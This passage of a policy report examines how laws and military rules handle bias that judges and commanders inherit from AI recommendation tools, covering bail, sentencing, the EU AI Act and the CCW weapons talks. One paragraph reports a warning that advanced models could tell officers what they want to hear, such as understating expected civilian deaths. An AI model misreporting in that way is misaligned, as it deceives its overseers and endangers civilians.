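Lavender is the most likely case of inherited bias. The officers told *+972 Magazine* that the people it wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, because they communicated in similar patterns to militants. These errors fell systematically on recognisable groups. Analysts who approved those names inherited the bias if they would not have picked them otherwise. But nobody has compared their decisions with those of analysts who worked without Lavender, and some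 analysts might have suspected the same people anyway.

The Minab strike may be part of a wider pattern. An old database includes former military sites that civilians now use and lacks civilian sites that the military has since taken over. Only the first error puts civilian buildings on a target list, so a commander who relies on old entries will tend to err by targeting civilian buildings. One strike cannot show how common this is, but Central Command could find out by checking a random sample of the old entries against recent images.

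## What the law requires of human decision-makers in the justice system

Few laws on AI in the justice system address inherited bias directly. Some ban decisions made by software alone, some require courts to warn judges about a tool or to test it, and the newest set standards for the people who oversee it. The illustrative model provides a test case for all of these laws. In it, a bail judge who would treat two groups equally when working alone starts to use a biased tool. The judge reads every file and rejects the tool's answer in 70 per cent of disagreements, but harmless people in group B are still 6 percentage points more likely than those in group A to face bail they did not need.

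### Bans on decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that another law authorises. Police and criminal courts mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, whose Article 11 contains a similar ban. A government can lift this ban only by passing a law with safeguards, which must include at least the right to have a person intervene.

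Both bans depend on the word "solely", so an organisation might try to avoid them by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidance that requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, explains that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data. The bail judge in the example easily meets this standard. The PANELFIT guidance also says the reviewer should be able to correct the machine's biases. The judge does that only in part, but the guidance is not law.

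Bans on fully automated decisions rarely affect criminal justice, because a person nearly always signs the decision. In *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells police and other law enforcement bodies that the rule is unlikely to affect their operations much.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, widened the GDPR's ban in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Michalsons' summary of the order. The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major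 EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that any human involvement at the bank made no difference because staff nearly always followed the score.

The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle how courts should read similar wording in the Law Enforcement Directive. If the same test applied to bail, the tools described earlier would probably pass. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained only 46 per cent of the people their tool recommended detaining, far from "almost all".

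The share of recommendations that a judge follows also doesn't show how much bias the judge has inherited. In the illustrative model, a judge whose own errors are independent of the system's follows 44 per cent of its wrong flags in group B, and a judge whose own errors overlap completely with the system's follows 70 per cent, yet both end up with the same error rate. A court applying the SCHUFA test would see the second judge as much more dependent on the software than the first.

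Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin. This rule comes closer to addressing inherited bias because it concerns the result rather than the procedure. But a defendant would need data from many cases to show a 6-point gap. It is also uncertain whether the rule covers a tool that leaves out ethnicity but uses inputs that correlate with it.

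The GDPR's ban may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the European Commission's proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft by member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

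Even an unchanged ban would cover few of the systems in this field, because almost all those used in criminal courts assist human decision-makers instead of replacing them. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When is a decision automated*, using cases from migration and asylum, that the legal categories do not fit such systems.

### State laws that require a human decision-maker

In 2025 Virginia passed a law specifically on AI in criminal justice, which took effect on 1 July. The Code of Virginia (2025) now requires the judge or other responsible official to make each decision from pretrial detention to parole, and forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said it would prevent over-reliance on AI tools, many of which he called biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

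Virginia legislators considered other wording. One draft defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving the tool's output before anyone used it. Another said that a tool's output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision. The final text has neither provision. A judge who detained someone solely because of a score would have broken the law under the second draft. That judge arguably complies with the law as passed, because a human made the decision, and the more careful judge in the example certainly does.

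The law also makes any use of a recommendation "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". This preserves a defendant's existing rights but gives no new right to see how a tool works or to have someone test it. The definition of an AI tool covers any algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so even a simple points table almost certainly counts.

Judges in Virginia often rejected the sentencing tool's recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison, so over-reliance on the tool may not have been the main problem there. The law provides no remedy when a judge wrongly rejects a recommendation to release someone.

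Some states require judges to explain decisions that depart from a tool's recommendation. Under New Jersey's bail reform law, for example, a judge whose release order departs from the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order. Written reasons help an appeal court spot an override based on a misleading cue. But if only overrides need an explanation, following the tool takes less work, which could make judges more likely to defer to it in close cases. Requiring reasons for every decision would avoid this.

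### Warnings to the judge

The best-known American judgment on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowed courts to use them but required written warnings. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges involving a car that police linked to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

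The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited what judges may do with the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may consider them when deciding, for example, whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community, but they must not be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

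- the company has refused to disclose how it calculates the scores;
- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested them on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk too often;
- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

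The third warning refers to the possible bias at issue in the COMPAS dispute but gives the judge no way to correct for it. It doesn't indicate how large the bias might be or whether it affects the defendant in front of the judge. A judge who tried to compensate by discounting every Black defendant's score would be treating people differently by race, which would invite a legal challenge.

The experimental evidence on whether warnings help is also mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that they can. But the hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's experiment knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate, and the AI still reversed the direction of their gender bias.

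The requirement for independent reasons is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a judge can cite a fact that already raised the score. A judge might see a high score, decide on prison, and give the defendant's four earlier convictions as the independent reason, even though those convictions contributed to the score. The explanation would be true and would satisfy *Loomis*, even if the judge would have chosen probation without seeing the score.

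In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court gave weight to this. He may well have been right, but the loan experiment and the Dane County trial both suggest that people are poor judges of how a score has affected them.

Loomis did not claim that the court had discriminated against him because of his race. A defendant who did would have to overcome *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). In that case, the US Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences, because the defendant had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. A judge who inherits a bias from software has no such purpose, so this kind of constitutional claim would probably fail even if the defendant could prove the bias.

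### Duties to test the tool

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether the prison service had checked its assessment tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Their results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

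Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The court held, by seven to two, that this duty covers the results of such tools and that the service had breached it. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without finding out whether they were.

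Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased or that any official had relied on them too much. The judgment is unusually relevant to inherited bias because it puts the duty on the institution, which can look for errors that can't be seen in any single file. If the county in the bail example had a similar duty, it would have to compare the tool's errors in groups A and B, and it would find a 20-point gap.

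The duty is limited to one prison service, because it comes from a statute about that service. The court's only remedy was a declaration that the service had failed to meet the duty. The court rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian constitution, partly because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. It did not decide how the service should respond to the research, saying only that the service might have to stop using a tool or change how it used it. A tool can also pass a test of average accuracy while making unequal errors, as COMPAS did, so whether it passes depends on what the institution measures.

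A 2019 California law requires agencies that use pretrial risk tools to validate them at least every three years and to publish information about them, including any difference in their effect by race or sex. Idaho passed a law the same year that requires the builders of such tools to open their data and methods to public inspection, so a company there could not rely on trade secrecy as the maker of COMPAS did in Wisconsin.

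Such testing finds bias in the tool but does not measure the judge's decisions. If a county corrected the tool's bias after several years, a judge who had learned its pattern might still repeat it. To detect this, the county would have to compare the judge's own error rates across groups, which the selective labels problem makes difficult.

### The EU AI Act's standards for oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the other laws in this section because it regulates the quality of the human review. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article also names automation bias and requires that those people be able to stay aware of it, particularly when a system gives recommendations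 for a human decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Having a person in charge does not exempt a tool from these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk. What counts is the purpose for which the developer intends the system. The guidelines, which the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, give these examples from the justice system:

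| Purpose of the system | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Estimating for a criminal court whether someone will reoffend | High-risk, with no exemption, because it profiles people |
| Supporting a probation officer's assessment for parole | High-risk |
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents from the facts of a case and suggesting how they apply | High-risk |
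| Collecting and sorting convictions and reports for a case file | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions it misses | Exempt, as an improvement to completed human work |
| Transcribing hearings, or assigning cases to judges by workload | Not a high-risk use |

Errors can enter during preparatory tasks, although exempting them makes sense for a program that only puts papers in order. In San Francisco, Lamonte Mims's assessment was wrong because it omitted a jail term, the kind of fact that file-sorting software could also miss. The guidelines partly address this by treating linked components as one system when their joint output influences the decision. A sorter that fed a risk score would therefore lose its exemption, but one that prepared a file for an official to read would keep it, even though an official who relied on an incomplete file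 could make the same mistake.

The simplest court tools may also not count as AI under the Act. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people. Statisticians derived the PSA's points from data, but the finished tool only adds up fixed numbers. A European court with a similar tool could argue that the Act does not apply, but that argument would be hard to make under Virginia's definition.

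If the Act did apply, the judge in the example would probably satisfy Articles 14 and 26, because the judge has training and authority, knows about automation bias, and often overrides the tool. Article 14 addresses relying too much on a system, but a judge can inherit bias without doing that. The article also contains no warning about algorithm aversion. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city could have met its standard while making worse forecasts than the tool they overrode.

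Other parts of the Act address the tool's own bias. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. In the model, this would shrink both the system's 20-point gap and, as a result, the judge's 6-point gap. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later ones. A court tool that assigns fixed points would not fall under that rule, even if the jail sentences it influenced added points at a later hearing.

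The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes it easier to study how people contribute to bias when they use AI. It recognises that discrimination can also result from the actions of the organisations that use high-risk systems, and therefore lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A court could use this power to compare decisions about different groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each. But the regulation states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

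The same regulation relaxed the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee a particular level. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 stayed the same, so the people who oversee high-risk systems will still need adequate training once those articles apply.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. Its stated reasons are that the technical standards developers need were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

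Many court tools will have longer to comply. A system already in use by 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its developer significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exception covers a type and model of system rather than each copy, so a company could sell a risk tool to one court in November 2027 and the same unchanged tool to another in 2029, and neither court would have to meet the oversight standards until August 2030. Until then, a defendant in the EU who suspects that a biased score influenced a judge has to rely mainly on data protection law, national criminal procedure and general laws against discrimination.

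### Rules for judges who use generative AI

Courts have mostly regulated chatbot use through guidance to their own judges and staff. The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance to federal courts on 31 July 2025. It advises judges and staff to check all AI-generated content independently and cautions against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI. It leaves each court to write its own policy.

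The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but does not recommend it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. It warns that a chatbot's answers will reflect errors and biases in its training data, and makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Canada's Federal Court went further in December 2023, committing not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

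California's rules address bias most directly. A rule that the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must require staff to take reasonable steps to check AI output for accuracy and to remove biased or offensive content. The council issued similar, non-binding advice for judges' work on cases.

Two American cases from July 2025 show what happens when people skip these checks. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a ruling in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools. The original order named people who were not involved in the case and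 quoted words that were not in the law.

The judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, published that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, against office policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with the draft. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and both then tightened their procedures. Wingate's office now attaches printed copies of the cases a draft cites.

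A judge was responsible for each of those rulings, so a rule that only required human involvement would not have prevented them. Most of the guidance asks for citation checks, which would have. Lawyers caught these errors because anyone can look up a quotation and find that it does not exist. But if a chatbot had given accurate citations while consistently describing one group of claimants as less believable, a citation check would not have revealed the bias. California's instruction to remove biased content would help only if the bias showed in the wording of a single draft.

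The EU's classification might not cover such cases either. A product designed to draft judgments is high-risk, but a general chatbot usually is not, because its developer did not intend it for that purpose. A court that formally adopted a chatbot for drafting might take on the developer's duties under the Act, since it would have changed the product's purpose. The Act's effect is much less clear when a clerk uses one without permission.

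In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child's family should have to pay fees for his therapy, and had included the answers in a ruling in the child's favour. The Court let the ruling stand because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between consulting AI before and after deciding. In Green and Chen's tests of different ways to present a risk score, the racial gap in the score's influence was smallest when people had to make their own estimate first.

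## What law and policy require of commanders who use AI recommendations

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so its rules on oversight and automation bias do not bind an army choosing targets. Commanders must follow the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, and their own government's policies. States wrote most of the laws of war before this software existed. Those laws do not mention AI advice, but they apply whatever technology helped plan an attack.

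### Duties under the laws of war

Distinction means forces may attack only fighters, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives such as bases and weapons stores. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful and to limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew facing an incoming missile has to check less than staff planning a strike on a fixed building.

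Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that this is one of the few places where the laws of war clearly imply a human decision-maker. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution are also part of customary law, which binds every state.

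None of these rules specifies how certain a commander must be. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage. A score of 90 out of 100 therefore has no legal meaning until the commander knows what it measures. It might mean that 90 per cent of people with that score proved to be fighters, or only that the person ranks above 90 per cent of the population. In the second case, if 2 per cent of the population are fighters, at most a fifth of the people in the top tenth can be fighters.

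To judge proportionality, an officer must also know how the software counts civilians. Suppose it detects 30 phones in an apartment block and reports 30 civilians. If only 60 per cent of local people carry a phone, a better estimate is 30 / 0.6 = 50. An officer who doesn't know that the number comes from phones can't correct it, and will weigh the military advantage against too low a count. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that advanced models could cause a similar error by giving officers the answers they want. Researchers have seen such behaviour in experiments, and in a headquarters a model might understate expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

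The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The same reasoning would protect an officer misled by software, if trusting it was reasonable. Such trust is harder to defend if the officer never asked how often the software was wrong, or ignored a warning that the data were years old, as commanders reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

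The duty of precaution can also count against an officer who distrusts software. If a program can compare old and new satellite pictures of every target in an hour, that comparison is feasible, and skipping it is harder to excuse. Algorithm aversion, like automation bias, can therefore create a legal problem.

Inherited bias is harder to address under these rules because they mostly apply to one attack at a time. An officer might lawfully approve each target, on evidence that would satisfy any reasonable commander, yet over thousands of cases wrongly approve more men from one district than from another because the software is biased. But Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, which arguably includes those who chose the software and set its cut-off. They can examine its results across many cases. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to check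 Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the main legal question concerns the people who set those levels.

Greipl argues that the laws of war assume a decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the tools. Real officers fall short of this, and software does not correct it, because it carries its developers' assumptions and influences how officers see a situation. Even software that never labels anyone a lawful target may affect whom an officer treats as one. Greipl would therefore look for control across a system's whole life, from the decision to buy it to the review after its use. She thinks giving officers more time to question a recommendation may help but is unlikely to be enough.

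### Directive 3000.09 and systems that only recommend

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, attacks only targets that a person has selected.

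American officials have long argued that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This standard does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise enough judgement over a missile-defence system by deciding when and where to switch it on.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the directive for leaving out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks a commander's options. The directive can cover a missile that hits a building, but not the program that proposed the building as a target. This gap remained when they wrote their memo, after the United States had begun using such software against Iran. They argue that policymakers neglected these systems because they wrongly assumed that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the software narrows the options before the person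 starts to decide.

A person already has to decide, and the laws of war already bind that person. This is the usual reason given for not adding a rule, and it is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be responsible. It addresses inherited bias less well, because the clinicians in the emergency-call experiment also made every decision themselves, and biased recommendations still changed what they did.

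In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) defends the American phrase on different grounds. She thinks putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that requiring direct control can overload people and cause accidents. For example, under the Navy's manual, F/A-18 fighter pilots must stay "out of the loop" and watch during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because their corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn would rely on testing, training and doctrine, which armed forces have unusual power over.

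Pilots should not override the jet's computer during launch, because the Navy can see whether each launch succeeds and so has strong evidence that the computer does better than the pilot. An army often never learns whether the people it attacked were fighters, so it has much less reason to tell officers not to override an AI's recommendations.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to recommendation systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that used one. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. Military lawyers would also have to review the software, as they do with new weapons.

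Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of staff time. For 1,000 targets, three stages and ten minutes per check, it would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working a 12-hour shift. An army could do this for a list it prepares over months, but in a fast-moving battle it would have to attack fewer targets, hurry the checks or find more staff. The reviews would also do little good if all three reviewers looked at the same outdated record.

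Gaps in policy can carry over into contracts with AI companies. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes how the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that reportedly bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That protection depends on what the policy requires, and it does not address a model that recommends targets to a person.

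### Meaningful human control

The Red Cross and many campaigners want rules that preserve meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand a use of force, be able to influence it, and be answerable for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines the idea more precisely through two conditions, called tracking and tracing, which apply to the people and machines together.

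Tracking means that the whole system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind them. One test is to imagine changing a relevant fact. If a barracks becomes a clinic, either the software should stop recommending it as a target or the officer should reject the recommendation. Another test is to imagine changing an irrelevant fact. If an officer approves an attack on a harmless man but would have spared him had he lived in another district, the system is responding to something that gives no reason to attack him.

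Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible. Here is how the two conditions apply to an officer who approves a recommended target:

| Situation | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
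| A barracks became a clinic last month, but no person or data source in the process would reveal it | Not met | Met only if someone could have understood this blind spot and answers for it |
| The process would detect the change, but nobody involved can find out how often the software is wrong | Met for this fact | Not met |
| The officer understands the software and its average error rate, but its bias still leads to more wrongful approvals in one district | Not met for people in that district | Probably met |

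The last row describes inherited bias. The officer could satisfy a rule that required only training, information and accountability, but the decisions would fail the tracking condition because they depend partly on where people live. An army would have to compare errors across districts to detect this bias.

Human approval is not necessary under this account, because a missile-defence system that fires by itself could meet both conditions if it reliably responded to the right facts and its commander understood it. Approval is also not sufficient, because an officer could sign off on every target without meeting either condition.

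The conditions are hard to enforce. No process responds to every morally relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for how responsive it must be. Tracing requires only one person with the right understanding, who could be an engineer with no power to stop the attack. The officer who has that power could then be blamed for a design flaw that only the engineer could see. Kahn is less worried about responsibility because armed forces already assign it when ships run aground or planes crash, and she expects them to do the same for autonomous systems.

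### International texts on bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve the use of AI to understand its limits, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". They should also take steps to minimise unintended bias in the systems.

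A UN expert group has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, has separate clauses on the two problems:

| Text | What it covers | Automation bias | Bias in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
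| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI, including advice | Train people to reduce the risk | Take steps to minimise unintended bias |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons only | Prevent and mitigate "as much as possible" | The same, including for bias in data sets |

Having both clauses makes sense because, in the illustrative model, halving either the system's bias or the reviewer's readiness to switch to its answer would cut the final gap from 6 points to 3, and halving both would cut it to 1.5. But a reviewer who switches less often also rejects more good advice, so cleaning up the data is the safer remedy.

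The draft's wording on automation bias has become less demanding in one respect. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 version under which states were to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. The December version replaced this with "prevent and mitigate", which removed the explicit instruction to find out whether people in the armed forces rely on software too much.

During the final negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias, and one delegation backed the provisions on both kinds of bias, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate argues that possible algorithmic bias is a reason to test weapons in conditions as unpredictable as real combat, and accepts a Red Cross suggestion to add the word "representativeness".

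The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mainly proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and letting the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not after they get off, and a machine could easily miss the change. These limits would prevent many errors caused by bias, because a weapon that cannot target people would not have to distinguish fighters from civilians. However, they would not apply to a database like Lavender, which leaves the attack to a person.

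### Where a recommendation system fits

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that work with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that only displays a list of targets cannot attack anything, so by itself it falls outside this description.

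AI targeting software might fall within the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as part of a larger network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery could do without. The adopted text refers more loosely to components "operating together". Read literally, it could include targeting software merely because the software can send data to an autonomous weapon. States that accept this reading might have to give the software the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

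The chair's explanation supports a broad reading in one respect. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, and that they had rejected proposals based on its purpose or main function. A network that can attack by itself could therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if an army always has a person approve its targets.

States also disagreed about what the person must do. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella reports that at the March 2026 session the United States rejected "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer can act carefully and in good faith while approving a target on bad data, so the American wording is more about the officer's attitude than about any power to prevent a mistake. Varella writes for a campaign that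 wants a ban, and Kahn's defence of "appropriate levels of human judgment" shows that the objection to "control" is not simply a way to avoid responsibility.

Turkey took a middle position, joining the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian negotiators got provisions on ethics and oversight removed from the draft. They could do this because the U.N. report required consensus, so any one country could have blocked it.

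### The November 2026 review conference

CCW member countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to turn the expert group's work into a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules.

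*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for such rules was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the text had been reduced to a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3.30 am. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

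The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write that instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The result matters less for software that only recommends targets, because even the stronger proposals concerned autonomous weapons. An officer who approves AI-recommended targets has the same duties under international law as before the conference.

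### The argument that lawful strikes can still do too much harm

Most of these rules are meant to prevent unlawful attacks. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, both specialists in international law, argue that recommendation systems could greatly increase destruction even if every target were lawful and every review careful. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but do not require them. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes out of mercy or for political reasons, and often because they could not find more. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint, and think that recommendation systems weaken it by removing the difficulty of finding targets.

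An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an army's lawyers would accept every strike in this table as proportionate:

| Type of target | Number of targets | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior commanders | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Rocket launchers | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Junior fighters at home | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |

An army that can find and review only 220 targets will probably concentrate on the commanders and launchers, and can expect to kill 300 civilians. With software that also finds the junior fighters, it could attack all 2,220 targets and expect to kill 4,300. The proportionality rule applies to the harm and military advantage of each attack and sets no limit on the total, so it would not prevent this. Human reviewers would not prevent it either if they only checked that each target was lawful.

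Shereshevsky and Shany discuss several responses, including stricter limits on proportionality. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. With a limit of one expected death per strike, the army in the example could attack only the launchers, and the expected toll would fall to 200. It could not attack the senior commanders unless it overcame the presumption. A high-value rule would let it attack the commanders, with an expected toll of 100 if only they counted as high-value and 300 if the launchers did too.

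Shereshevsky acknowledges that high value is hard to define. He also warns that stricter limits could reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, since moving a few families into a headquarters might be enough to protect it. If the limits applied only to AI-assisted strikes, an army could avoid them by having an analyst find the same target again without AI, and they might discourage forces from using software that helps them spare civilians. Applying the limits to every strike would solve both problems, but armed forces would resist that even more.

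Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies would cause much less destruction without the software. In a bitter urban war, they might attack as many targets as their analysts could find by hand. Armies have destroyed whole cities without AI. To measure the software's effect, researchers would need to know how many targets an army found, rejected and attacked before and after adopting it, and how intense the fighting was in each period. Armed forces seldom publish such records.

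## Whether a duty of human review protects people, and what makes review work better

Many laws and policies allow an imperfect system on the condition that a person reviews its recommendations. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this condition can do more harm than good. Green, who also ran several of the bail experiments with Chen, reasons as follows:

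1. Oversight rules rely on people to catch a system's errors.
2. People do not catch them reliably.
3. The rules therefore make flawed tools look safe, and shift the blame for any harm from the institutions that adopted the tools to the people who use them.

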